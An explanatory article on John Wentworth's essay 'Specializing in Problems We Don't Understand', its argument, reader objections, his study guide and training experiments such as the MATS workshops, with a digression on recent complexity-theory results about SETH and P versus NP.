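# John Wentworth's "Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand" and its use in AI alignment research

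## What does the post argue?

In *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, a LessWrong essay from April 2021, John Wentworth argues that a person can specialise in problems that no field yet knows how to solve, and that the skills this takes carry over from one field to another. Such a specialist would look for problems in any subject where the standard methods fail, whereas most specialists choose a subject, such as plasma physics or cancer biology.

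Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he said he came to alignment through two other subjects. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information and made decisions, but their models of it contain only simple dynamics, and Wentworth wanted to know how to get from the models to that description. Around the same time, he was asking whether a financial market behaves like a single agent with consistent preferences, and he found that it does not. In *The Plan* (2025), one of his yearly posts on how to solve alignment, he names his main subject as natural abstraction, the idea that some summaries of a physical system, such as the temperature of a gas, suit any observer, whatever kind of mind it has.

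An older About page describes LessWrong, where the post appeared in 2021, as an online community for the study of human rationality. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, as William Gasarch notes in his review of *The Engines of Cognition*, a book of essays from the forum. The post has little to do with AI, mentioning neural networks and artificial general intelligence only in lists of hard problems. Wentworth applied its argument to alignment in later posts.

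### Paradigms and fields without one

Wentworth writes that a problem we don't understand probably needs "a whole new paradigm". The term comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a scientific achievement that later researchers take as their model, including its laws, applications and instruments. Newton's *Opticks* was a paradigm in the eighteenth century. It was impressive enough to win followers away from rival schools, and it left them plenty of problems to work on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he also used the word more broadly, for everything that members of a mature science share, from theories and instruments to values. Research inside a paradigm resembles solving a crossword, because the researcher can expect that a solution exists and knows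 roughly what kind of method will find it.

Students of light before Newton had no such expectation. One school thought light was particles coming off objects, another that it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and a third that the eye gave something off. Because nothing was agreed, each writer on optics "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations" and addressed much of his book to the other schools. Later writers call a field in this state preparadigmatic; Kuhn's term was "pre-paradigm".

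A mature science can also enter what Kuhn called a crisis, when results pile up that its paradigm cannot explain and its members lose confidence. Wentworth never uses the word "preparadigmatic", and his examples include fields it doesn't describe. Plasma physicists share a large body of theory but still have no fusion power plant, while research on the inner workings of neural networks looks more like optics before Newton. The difference matters for his advice because a new paradigm in a mature science has to keep most of the old one's problem-solving power, so whoever proposes it must know the old one well. A preparadigmatic field has much less established knowledge, so an outsider loses less by lacking it.

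### The argument step by step

Wentworth starts by listing things we basically understand, including bridges and skyscrapers, preventing and treating infections, satellites, cars, gas pipelines and databases. He then lists things we basically don't understand, including fusion power, cancer, high-temperature superconductors, genetic engineering, changes in the value of money, and both biological and artificial neural networks.

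The difference is whether more money and staff can solve the problem. A skyscraper takes many people from many trades, but nobody seriously doubts that enough of them will get it built. More people and money may not solve fusion or cancer, because someone has to do foundational research before anyone knows what to spend the money on. Wentworth had made a similar point in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020). An American president can give people orders but cannot order a virus to stop replicating. Some set of orders to people would probably end an epidemic cheaply, but no president has known which orders to give.

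Wentworth also argues that people respond to familiar problems by executing an adaptation, a routine that has usually worked before. When every routine fails, they have to start from the goal and search for a way to reach it.

The argument then runs in four steps, which differ in what could show them to be wrong:

1. Some problems resist all the methods that specialists now have. Wentworth defines his class of problems this way, so the only question of fact is whether the class has any members. Fusion power and cancer are good candidates.
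2. Existing specialist knowledge does not suffice for these problems. This is true by definition. If it reliably solved a problem, the problem would belong on the other list.
3. What such problems mainly require is general skill. Wentworth names empiricism, noticing patterns and bottlenecks, building models, and principles of design. This is an empirical claim and could be false.
4. A person can make a specialty of that general skill and take it from one field to the next. This too is empirical, and it is the main claim of the post.

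The claim about general skill does not follow from the definition. The definition concerns the specialist knowledge that exists today, but a problem that resists every living specialist may still need deeper specialist knowledge that nobody has yet. Perhaps someone will cure cancer by spending twenty years on one family of tumours and learning things about them that no general training would suggest. Specialist knowledge can also be necessary even when it is insufficient. It might be nine tenths of what a solution takes, in which case a generalist without it would make no progress.

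Wentworth's fusion example contains a more careful version of the claim. He reasons that if existing models of hot plasma are not enough, anyone who wants an advantage over plasma specialists in finding better ones needs skills from somewhere else. This version is easier to defend because it is only about what one more person can add. Plasma physicists have presumably tried what their training suggests, so a newcomer with the same training will mostly repeat their attempts. In a comment under the post, Eric Raymond offered a similar rule of thumb, which is to guess how other people have attacked an unsolved problem and avoid those approaches, since one that worked would probably have succeeded already. Wentworth does not consider that a newcomer could also gain an edge by going further into plasma physics than anyone has gone, with a new instrument or a better measurement.

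Kuhn's history gives some support to both sides. He thought that the beliefs guiding a young science often have to come from outside it, perhaps from another science, which favours imported skills. But his account of electricity in the early eighteenth century favours deep work inside a field. Of several competing schools, the one that took electricity to be a fluid gave special attention to conduction and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Its members had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Kuhn remarks that someone exploring nature casually might never have discovered the jar. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining it did more than anything else to make his theory the field's first paradigm. One episode cannot settle how paradigms usually arise, but this one shows that narrow, deep work by people already in a field can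 produce them.

A reader called adamShimi questioned whether the general skill is a single skill. He compared Wentworth's two kinds of problem to engineering and research, and thought the post had neglected the skill of formulating good problems. He argued that simplifying a precisely stated problem is a different ability from making a vague problem precise, which has far fewer transferable techniques. Wentworth accepted that he had left out problem formulation. But he denied that the two abilities are separate on problems where the current paradigm fails, because researchers usually get their idea of what counts as simple from the paradigm. Simplifying the hard part of such a problem is then conceptual work, even when the problem looks precise. If adamShimi is right, a specialist in problems we don't understand needs several talents that may not occur together in one person, and some of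 them may be hard to teach.

### Gears-level models

One of the general skills on Wentworth's list is building models, and he explains in two earlier essays which kind he values. *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) begins with a closed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. An analyst records hundreds of thousands of turns and fits a statistical model that predicts the wheel from the crank very accurately. The model contains no information about what is in the box, since three gears or five could produce the same data. A gears-level model describes the internal parts and how they act on each other, so it makes predictions that someone can test by opening the box. Those predictions could be wrong even if the model got every turn of the wheel right.

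The extra knowledge is useful when conditions change. For example, someone might attach a motor that turns the crank faster than anyone has turned it by hand, or flip a switch on top of the box that nobody had touched before. The analyst has no data for either case, but a mechanic who has seen the gears can work out what will happen.

Wentworth's real-world example is the Phillips curve. Almost a century of economic records showed low unemployment whenever inflation was high, so policymakers were tempted to think they could create jobs by printing money. In the 1970s central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it, and both inflation and unemployment stayed high for several years. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted that the pattern would break. Their models had gears, in this case individual people who form expectations about prices and act on them.

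Such models take a lot of work to build, and *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019) treats that work as an investment. Wentworth's example is a maze, which people usually solve by trial and error. A solver might instead study the walls and find a long unbroken chain of them with a single gap, so that any route from one side to the other must pass through the gap. Finding the chain can take as long as solving the maze, and the effort is wasted if the solver makes only one trip. It is worthwhile if the solver has to cross the same maze many times between different points.

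He also describes an experiment in which groups shifted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best setting by trial and error, but hardly got better at predicting how other settings would perform. A different ramp could have forced them to start over, even though the mathematics of the wheel would have stayed essentially the same. Wentworth does not recommend gears for everyone. He thinks a startup with six months of money left should take the quick results of trial and error. mr-hire mostly agreed with him in a 2020 talk, *When Gears Go Wrong*, but thought that the rationalist community too rarely asks whether gears are a good investment.

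Records of what worked before are least useful on a new problem, because conditions have changed. Wentworth therefore expects the effort of building gears-level models to be worthwhile for someone who keeps meeting new problems. But knowing where the gap is in one maze helps with every route through that maze, not with routes through other mazes. Similarly, a gears-level model of a fusion plasma would be deep specialist knowledge of plasma, which Wentworth plays down when he argues for general skill. The habit of building such models, and mathematical tools that suit many of them, could carry over between fields.

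The 2021 post discusses gears only briefly. It lists learning "the gears of a system" as one of six reasons to study a subject, gives physiology classes for doctors as the example, and returns to the idea in two of its suggested exercises.

### Do the two lists hold up?

The top-voted comment on the post proposed another explanation of the lists. Its anonymous writer observed that people can easily experiment on the understood problems, in reality or in simulation, while experiments on the others are very expensive or unethical. Testing a plasma at the scale of a power plant costs billions. Cancer researchers can kill tumours in a dish or a rat but have no working mock-up of a human body. If this is the real difference, the scarce input is good data, which money can buy. Fusion would then be partly a problem of resources, which Wentworth's definition rules out.

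The explanation fits several entries well and others badly. Satellites are on the understood list even though they are costly to launch. Artificial neural networks are cheap to experiment on, but they are on the list of things we don't understand. The commenter made an exception for them, calling them tractable but new, though Wentworth still called them completely opaque on AXRP a year later. Cheap experiments may also be a result of understanding rather than its cause. Engineers can test a bridge cheaply on a computer because the theory of structures is reliable enough to replace tests on the bridge itself.

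Another reader, romeostevensit, divided the hard cases further. In some, each experiment costs too much, or researchers lack the tools to control or measure what matters. In others, the space of possible answers is too large for experiments to narrow down, or researchers are unclear about what they are looking for. These distinctions are more useful than a single dividing line because money helps with missing tools and expensive experiments, while Wentworth's general skills are most likely to help when people are confused about the question.

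ChristianKl disputed the list of understood problems. He asked why, if we understand bridges, we build so few and they cost more than they did a hundred years ago. He also asked why, if we understand infections, patients in world-class hospitals still catch them, including some that resist treatment. Wentworth replied that these difficulties come from incentives and coordination, such as doctors not consistently washing their hands, and have nothing to do with the physical systems. In his view, the problem people don't understand is how to design institutions.

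The reply works for bridges, which ChristianKl admitted to knowing little about. But it means the same subject can be on both lists, depending on how someone words the task. "Make a bridge that stands" is a problem we understand, while "get a bridge built at a reasonable price" is apparently one we don't. The reply is weaker for infections, because ChristianKl responded with a biological argument. He said that sterilising a hospital also removes harmless bacteria, which leaves room for the few that thrive around people and disinfectant. He expected hospitals to move within fifty years from killing all bacteria to cultivating a healthy mix, and called this a new paradigm. Whether or not he is right about hospitals, a method that usually works can keep people from noticing what they don't understand.

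These objections weaken Wentworth's remark that most problems separate "pretty cleanly" more than they weaken his main claim, which requires only that existing methods fail on some problems. They matter more to a reader who wants to act on the post, because the same persistent problem might require general skill, a bigger laboratory or a better hospital manager.

### Reception

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, curated the post, which means selecting it for wider attention, and called its subject one of the core problems of rationality, but admitted to not having really tried the exercises. The post came 42nd of 149 in the site's later vote on the posts of 2021, in which 238 people took part (*Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 2023, lists it as number 41 because it counts from zero). It also earned an honourable mention worth $100, part of the $2,800 that Wentworth received in *Prizes for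 the 2021 Review* (2023), the largest sum for any author. Alex Altair, reviewing the post for that vote, valued it mainly for pointing out that a person can get good at solving hard problems, and thought that most of its concrete advice served to convince readers of this. The post supports this claim largely with Wentworth's account of his own education.

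## How does one train for problems nobody understands?

The training method in Wentworth's 2021 post grew out of his college habit of keeping in mind a list of problems he did not know how to solve. He gives eleven examples: fusion energy, artificial general intelligence, ageing, time travel, NP-complete problems (a large family of problems, such as finding the shortest tour of many cities, that nobody knows how to solve quickly), the design of government institutions, beating the financial markets, restarting Moore's law, a flying broomstick, a genetically engineered dragon, and factoring large integers.

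Wentworth suggests keeping a list of 10 to 20 such problems. They can be fanciful, because their purpose is to provide something to try each new technique on. When he learned an interesting theorem or model, he applied it to one or more of them. His first targets for linear algebra, the mathematics of systems of linear equations, included financial markets, where he used it to construct uncorrelated assets. He also tried for a long time to factor integers with it. He doesn't report solving anything on the list.

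The list also helps in choosing what to study. Wentworth picked most of his college classes because they looked relevant to at least one of his problems, and usually to several. He advises prioritizing whatever removes a bottleneck in more than one problem. For a beginner this tends to be a basic skill, such as making a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation meant to be right to within a factor of ten) or finding out which equations describe a system. A student with only one problem in mind can't tell whether a tool is general or just happens to fit that problem.

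The last part of the method is to practise noticing, without a prompt, that a technique applies. Ordinary coursework gives little practice in this, because an exercise at the end of a chapter on linear algebra is obviously about linear algebra.

### A worked example: Proset

Wentworth illustrates the point with Proset, a card game he came across outside any class. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player must find a non-empty set of cards in which every colour appears an even number of times. Suppose the cards are red-blue, blue-green, red-green, and one with a single red dot. The first three are a solution because each colour appears on two of them.

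A person can see this at a glance, but a program needs a method. The obvious one is to try every subset. A set of $n$ cards has $2^n - 1$ nonempty subsets, which is 15 for four cards, about a million for twenty, and more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred. A computer checking a billion subsets a second would need about forty trillion years for the hundred cards.

The fast method starts by writing the cards as a matrix, with a column for each card and a row for each colour:

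| | red-blue | blue-green | red-green | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Green** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A choice of cards is then a vector $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$, with 1 for each card the player takes and 0 for each card left behind. The number of red dots is $x_1 + x_3 + x_4$, and all that matters is whether it is even. The arithmetic can therefore run modulo 2, where every even number counts as 0 and every odd number as 1, so that $1 + 1 = 0$. The rules of the game become three equations:

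$$x_1 + x_3 + x_4 = 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 = 0, \qquad x_2 + x_3 = 0$$

The vectors that satisfy all three make up the nullspace of the matrix. Any of them solves the game except the zero vector, which means taking no cards.

Row reduction finds the nullspace by adding rows together until the equations are easy to read. Adding the red row to the blue row turns the blue row into 0 1 1 1. Adding that new row to the green row leaves 0 0 0 1, which means $x_4 = 0$, so the single red card is not in any solution. The second row then gives $x_2 = x_3$ and the first gives $x_1 = x_3$. Setting $x_3$ to 1 gives $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, so the first three cards are the only solution. For a hundred cards and a hundred colours, the same procedure takes at most about a million additions of single digits.

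Anyone who has taken a course in linear algebra can carry out these steps. The hard part is noticing that a game about coloured dots is a nullspace problem. Wentworth says he learned to see this from his earlier attempts on markets, factoring and NP-complete problems. Factoring is a plausible source, because some standard methods, such as the quadratic sieve, look for a subset of numbers whose product is a perfect square. Every prime must appear an even number of times in that product, just as every colour must appear an even number of times in a Proset solution.

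Noticing also means seeing when a technique doesn't fit. If each colour had to appear a multiple of three times, the equations would look the same in arithmetic modulo 3. But their solutions could contain 2s, which would mean taking the same card twice, and a player cannot do that.

### Six uses of knowledge

If noticing is the hard step, a student can often look up the technique when needed. Wentworth lists six reasons to study a subject and argues that they call for different amounts of work. He says how deeply to study for three of them. The depths in brackets are only what his examples suggest.

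| Purpose of study | Wentworth's example | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| To use a skill or tool directly | Programming classes | In-depth practice |
| To learn the gears of a system, for problems unlike any seen before | Physiology for doctors | (Substantial) |
| To think about a system at a high level, for estimates and bottlenecks | Introductory fluid mechanics | A quick pass with the right background, more without it |
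| To uncover unknown unknowns, such as pitfalls nobody would think to check for | Introductory statistics | A quick first pass |
| To learn a field's jargon and common assumptions | Much of law school | (Moderate) |
| To tell experts from non-experts | Programming, for people who will not be programmers | (Moderate) |

He then suggests exercises to match. One is to find an application of a theorem that is qualitatively different from any the student has seen. Wentworth says he has found this very useful, and that it led to his work on whether a market behaves like a single agent. In another exercise, the student reads a problem described in everyday language and decides which keywords to search for, and so has to supply the technique. In a third, the student reads about a malfunction in some system and suggests the likely cause and the next test to run, which is practice in using gears-level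 models. For unknown unknowns, the student gets a proposed solution and has to find what is wrong with it.

Wentworth had seldom used such exercises himself, apart from course assignments. He thought them up in a conversation with another LessWrong user, to imitate what he had done naturally while working on his list. He guessed that they would build similar skills faster.

### The *Study Guide*

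Wentworth's *Study Guide* (November 2021) turned this framework into a syllabus for students who hope to work on such problems, especially in AI alignment. It covers several dozen subjects, from high-school chemistry to game theory. One section covers subjects, such as robotics and electronic circuits, that he considers useful in general but less useful for alignment. He repeats the advice to keep 10 to 20 hard problems and adds three principles that the earlier post had barely developed.

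Wentworth prioritizes breadth over depth because studying any one topic has diminishing returns. A student learns what questions to ask and what tools exist from the first exposure or two, and then at least knows what to look up.

The rule "be able to model anything" helps students find gaps in their knowledge. If a student couldn't model some system even in principle, and some field has good tools for modelling it, the student should learn that field. Wentworth remembers a differential equations course as his own turning point, because it took him from knowing how to model a few isolated kinds of things to knowing how to model all but a few. He also argues for the rule because intuitions about one problem often come from another system, and someone who can model anything can turn whatever analogy comes up into mathematics.

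The third principle is to study a lot of material. Wentworth recommends textbooks and online lectures on top of a normal course load, skipping prerequisites, and walking into classes at other universities, as he did about half a dozen times. A commenter who was leaving a job to study full-time asked how long this would take. Wentworth answered that most of the material had taken him five or six years, starting in high school, and that it could take other people a lot longer. He also stressed that nobody needs to cover the whole list, because each subject adds something by itself.

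This makes the training more demanding than the 2021 post suggests. It is easy to keep a list of problems, but learning enough techniques to try on them takes years.

### How deep should a student go?

An anonymous reader of the original post had already raised the question of how deeply to study each subject. One can always learn more probability theory, but that takes time from other subjects, and the post doesn't explain when to stop. The reader suggested that Wentworth might say to learn a subject well enough to use it on new problems, or well enough to build gears-level models with it, but neither answer was very satisfying.

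Wentworth replied that the stopping point depends on which of the six uses the student has in mind. He also recommended laziness, in the sense that a student who can reliably recognise when a technique applies can put off learning the rest until a problem requires it, provided there won't be too much time pressure later. Recognition is the only use that cannot wait, because people who don't recognise an opportunity never find out they should have studied for it.

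The answer is sensible, but it assumes that recognition comes early and with little study. Wentworth's own experience with linear algebra suggests otherwise. In the *Study Guide* he says he needed many passes to learn the subject well, and he counts three textbooks and two courses, followed by two more courses on linear systems. If all that study came before he played the card game Proset, he had studied a great deal of linear algebra by the time he saw a nullspace in it. A single course might have been enough, but the Proset example can't establish that.

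A commenter on the guide made a similar point and proposed studying one or two small topics in extreme depth. The commenter's example was the theory of formal grammars, normally an abstract part of computer science. Someone who studies it for long enough can use it to guess how easily an attacker could exploit the software that reads a given file format, because each format in effect lets the input run as a program on a hidden machine. The commenter doubted that people who stay with the basics get such insights, and warned that they may also be training themselves to ignore details. This is compatible with a broad education, but it suggests that people can see some connections between fields only after studying one of them deeply.

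### Is pure mathematics worth the time?

Wentworth thinks most pure mathematics is poor training. In the 2021 post he says that subjects such as abstract algebra and topology are presented as very general, but that what they reveal about a real problem is usually irrelevant or easy to notice some other way. One of his examples is the card game Proset, which can be solved by row reduction modulo 2. This technique is normally taught in abstract algebra, but he thinks anyone who understands ordinary row reduction can work it out. In the guide he calls introductory analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, mostly useless in practice except as training in proofs, which he considers necessary for alignment theory.

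Several readers of the guide disagreed. One argued that analysis, algebra and topology are fundamentals even for people with purely practical aims, and that much of applied probability depends on them. Wentworth answered that he would skip exactly these prerequisites, since intermediate courses usually review the useful parts. Another reader found basic abstract algebra very useful, for instance for the idea that symmetry means staying the same under certain operations, but admitted that many of these subjects consist mainly of a few concepts that someone could teach separately, which is close to Wentworth's position.

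That reader's best example came from topology. Anyone can see where the boundary of a shape is, but most people struggle to define it. The standard definition is that a point lies on the boundary if every disc around it, however small, contains points both inside and outside the shape. This definition is easy to understand, and the reader thought a smart child could probably reinvent it with a few hints. Wentworth's exercises include very little practice at finding such definitions, which is different from applying known techniques.

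### Recognising a technique and formulating a problem

This gap motivated adamShimi's distinction between simplifying a precise problem and making a vague one precise. Proset is already a precise problem, so the solver only has to find the right tool. The founders of computer science had to ask what a computation is, and recognising known techniques seems much less useful for that kind of question.

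Wentworth did offer some advice on the vague kind. To develop intuitions about a problem, he tries examples, attempts proofs to see where they fail, varies the problem, and looks for similar systems in the real world. He then translates the intuition into mathematics without adding anything to it. If he feels only that some quantity increases, he uses a generic increasing function rather than $x^2$, which would assume much more. The advice is useful, but it is closer to a description of good research habits than to a set of exercises.

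His example of a precise problem that resists simplification was P versus NP, the central open question of theoretical computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The question is whether the two classes are the same.

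Wentworth said that researchers had derived subproblems, such as the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), from P versus NP in mathematically straightforward ways. He thought these subproblems were not real simplifications, since they seemed to keep everything that makes P versus NP hard and were probably the same problem in a different form.

SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the $n$ variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. In $k$-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions with $k$ variables each, and trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. According to SETH, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. The ordinary exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the weaker claim that, for some $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time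 $2^{cn}$.

In October 2026 AI refuted both. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with William Gasarch. OpenAI's algorithm solves $k$-SAT, for any fixed $k$, in a time whose main factor is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $cn$ for every $c > 0$, so ETH is false. SETH implies ETH, so it is also false. Anthropic reached the same conclusion independently. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

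P versus NP stayed open because SETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If SETH were true, $k$-SAT would have no polynomial-time algorithm for large $k$, so P and NP would differ. Proving SETH would therefore settle P versus NP, so Wentworth was right that proving it would be no easier. But refuting SETH required only an algorithm somewhat faster than exhaustive search, which can still be far slower than any polynomial-time algorithm.

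The new algorithm is extremely slow. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It also gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because, as Fortnow points out, translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

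Wentworth's claim that the two problems were probably identical in substance has therefore turned out to be wrong. AI settled one and not the other, so they were not equally hard. His practical warning has held up better. A researcher who chose SETH in 2021 as a way into P versus NP, and then settled it, would still lack a way in. Fortnow wrote in December 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, that there are no good approaches to P versus NP.

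But Wentworth's explanation for the warning was wrong. He thought SETH was a poor subproblem because it kept the whole difficulty, but it could be settled without addressing any of it. Complexity theorists had worked with ETH since 1999 and based many other results on it without discovering this. Their experience supports Wentworth against adamShimi on one point, because choosing a good subproblem was evidently not routine even where every term had an exact definition. It also means someone training for such problems needs a kind of judgement that none of the suggested exercises develops.

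In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that solved a more promising simplification of P versus NP. Leslie Valiant had proposed this algebraic version, which allows only addition and multiplication, and theorists had treated it as a warm-up for the real problem since the late 1970s. The proofs show that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. However, the simplification removes something substantial, since algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for handling the full power of computation.

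In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that his confidence that P ≠ NP fell only from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then rose to 96% after the algebraic proof. He would not guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP was a day or more than a year away, while Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

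## Does the training work, and does the skill carry between fields?

Wentworth wants to train people because he thinks nobody can find enough people who already have the necessary skills. He made this argument in June 2021, two months after the original post, and summarised it a week later in *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), which announced his first attempt to teach his methods to someone else. In one of his examples, a team trying to engineer a manticore would need people who are excellent at developmental biology, quantitative reasoning, communication and more. The team can test applicants until it finds one with every skill, or take someone who lacks a few and teach them those.

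The number of people to test grows quickly with the number of skills required. Suppose one person in 32 is good enough at each skill, and that having one skill doesn't make a person more likely to have another. Then only one person in $32^m$ has all $m$ skills. Wentworth counts in bits, where each bit halves the pool, so a one-in-32 skill takes five bits and seven of them take 35. A world of 10 billion people provides only about 33 bits, so probably nobody has all seven skills. The table compares the size of the search with the time needed for training, assuming an arbitrary one year per skill.

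| Skills required | People to test for each success | Such people among 10 billion | Years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 312 million | 1 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 305,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 34 million | 298 | 5 |
| 7 | 34 billion | 0.3 | 7 |

Training time only adds up, as long as learning one skill doesn't make another harder to learn.

Wentworth also has a theory of why schools and companies mostly select people who already have skills instead of training them. Anyone who wants to train people systematically needs a test of whether the training worked, but they could use the same test to pick people who already pass, which is probably cheaper for ordinary jobs. This is a problem for his own project, because there is no good test of skill at problems that nobody can solve.

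### Objections to the arithmetic

Real skills are not independent. Gunnar_Zarncke, a LessWrong reader, pointed out that IQ correlates with all of them. Wentworth replied that general intelligence is mostly untrainable, and that skills are roughly independent among equally intelligent people. A recruiter can therefore select for intelligence first, but then faces the same exponential search among those who remain.

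The reply defends the shape of the curve but not necessarily the conclusion that the right people don't exist. As an invented example, if one person in a thousand is intelligent enough and one in four of those has each skill, about 600 people in the world have all seven skills, where the independent model predicted none. Whether a recruiter runs out of candidates depends on how strongly the skills are correlated, and Wentworth gave no estimate of that.

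Another reader, Dagon, objected that candidates do most of the selecting themselves, because the great majority of people never apply. Someone else noted that NASA can publish its requirements for astronauts and let ambitious children spend years acquiring them. Publishing requirements works when the employer knows what to ask for, but it helps less on a problem nobody understands, because the employer has to guess which skills are needed.

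People also differ in how easily they learn, as jimrandomh noted, so a programme that trains people still has to select them. This weakens the argument less than it seems to. If only half of all people could learn each of the seven skills, and these abilities were independent, one person in 128, or about 78 million people, could learn them all. Another reader asked whether training time grows linearly within one skill, for example from the best in a school class to the best in a thousand. Wentworth agreed that his argument mainly covers separate skills.

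All this arithmetic assumes that somebody knows how to teach the skills. Wentworth admitted that most institutions don't, and set out to learn how.

### One apprentice

Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research, had asked on LessWrong whether anyone doing interesting work wanted an apprentice. Wentworth had planned to choose someone at random from a shortlist of people with basic technical skills, because success with an obviously exceptional student would be weak evidence that the training worked. He took Aysajan instead, though he worried slightly that someone who would post such a request might have unusual initiative.

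The plan was to spend a few months on hard problems, mostly outside AI alignment because Wentworth considered alignment a difficult area to practise in. He wanted an apprentice rather than a class because he thought experts don't notice many of their own skills and so can't explain them. A student has to pick these up by watching, trying and getting feedback. Aysajan's early tasks included reading Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and a university course catalogue. He also looked for systems other than probability that satisfy the assumptions of Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few requirements on reasoning. He and Wentworth discussed how to model a change in India's farm subsidies.

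Wentworth didn't set a measure of success because he expected a good result to be obvious and thought any proxy would miss what he cared about. He had only one apprentice and no comparison group, so even a good result would have been hard to attribute to the training.

In a September 2022 comment, Wentworth wrote that the practice loop on hard problems had never "really properly got going". He thought he had given Aysajan too much freedom to choose problems and should have assigned them, especially early on. He had also taught technical material too soon, before Aysajan had the habit of keeping a concrete example in mind.

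So the apprenticeship barely tested the method, because the method was the part that never got started. It does suggest that keeping a list of hard problems won't organise another student's work the way it organised Wentworth's in college.

### The MATS workshops

Wentworth tried again in summer 2022 with a group at SERI MATS (now MATS), a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers. *MATS Models* (2022) describes how he put participants in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the others put vague ideas into words and writes up the results. The programme ran for three months, and the first three weeks or so of effort went into training.

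Workshop participants practised small habits of thought. In one exercise, a participant read the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and made up a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complained that the example was too vague. Wentworth found that practically nobody complained enough. In another, participants looked for three stable equilibria unlike any they had thought of before, to practise noticing where a concept applies. They also estimated how long each part of a program would take to run, and then ran it. About fifteen people wrote out a "game tree" of alignment, listing strategies, how each would fail, how to patch it and how the patch would fail. Many of them found the document unmanageable.

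Teams weaken Wentworth's argument against selection. Only one member of a team needs each skill, so the search also grows linearly with the number of skills. If one person in 32 has a given skill, finding seven specialists takes about 224 tests on average. Wentworth has two reasons, both rules of thumb from experience, to think teams can help only so much. He believes that only three people can actively work on the same thing at once. He also follows the alignment researcher Nate Soares in believing that turning a vague intuition into mathematics involves at most two people, with the second only helping the first to explain it. If Wentworth is right, one person still needs many of the skills.

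Participants reported "pretty high value" from doing each workshop once. Wentworth said he had no idea how often people should repeat the workshops or whether the skills would last. He estimated that producing researchers with skills like his own would take more like a year, and said the three weeks had left out technical knowledge and practice on hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of five such problems, including the Collatz conjecture and fast matrix multiplication. He insists that the student must try to solve such a problem outright, not just make progress on it.

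The two omitted parts make up most of what Wentworth's 2021 post recommends, so the summer programme tested only a set of supplementary exercises. Participants' approval is weak evidence that even those work, because people can enjoy a workshop and get a good idea during it without being any better at research a month later.

A participant named Rohan describes the next cohort in more detail in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022). The cohort met online for six weeks in the autumn, with four workshops a week of about an hour each, or little more than 24 hours in total. Rohan called it a very good experience and planned to repeat several exercises. He especially liked trying to define the boundary of an agent mathematically, which he had never thought of attempting and found surprisingly tractable.

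Other workshops went less well for him. One asked participants to write a program for an imaginary computer of unlimited speed, for example to find the goals inside a neural network, and he couldn't think how to start. In the week on experiments, he and some others made little progress analysing a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Wentworth commented that many exercises had probably needed more time, and that he had botched the workshop on conjectures, where participants turned an intuitive concept into mathematics but never claimed anything about it. Wentworth had run the same workshop before with "differently-selected people", who had needed quite different help, so what looks like the effect of a workshop may depend heavily on who attends.

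A few of the exercises had clear right answers. In one, participants had to predict where a ball rolling off a toy ramp would land and place a cup there, ideally on the first attempt. Wentworth could have tested whether people improved by giving them a series of tasks like this before and after the course, but neither account reports such a comparison.

### From training back to selection

Raemon, the moderator who had curated the 2021 post, reviewed the argument for training after watching these attempts. He was somewhat optimistic about Wentworth's programme but thought he was "another couple years out" from knowing how well it had worked. In his experience, earlier programmes in the rationalist community seemed to work mostly by selection. Instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had complained to him that they found people who already had the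 spark but rarely gave it to anyone who lacked it. Raemon thought the workshops still helped the people who had it develop.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth wrote that he had tried training people to some extent and now thought there was no substitute for years of technical study. He recommended recruiting people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. Physicists, he said, tend to see ways to start on the hard parts of alignment as soon as they understand them, while typical science undergraduates shy away from them.

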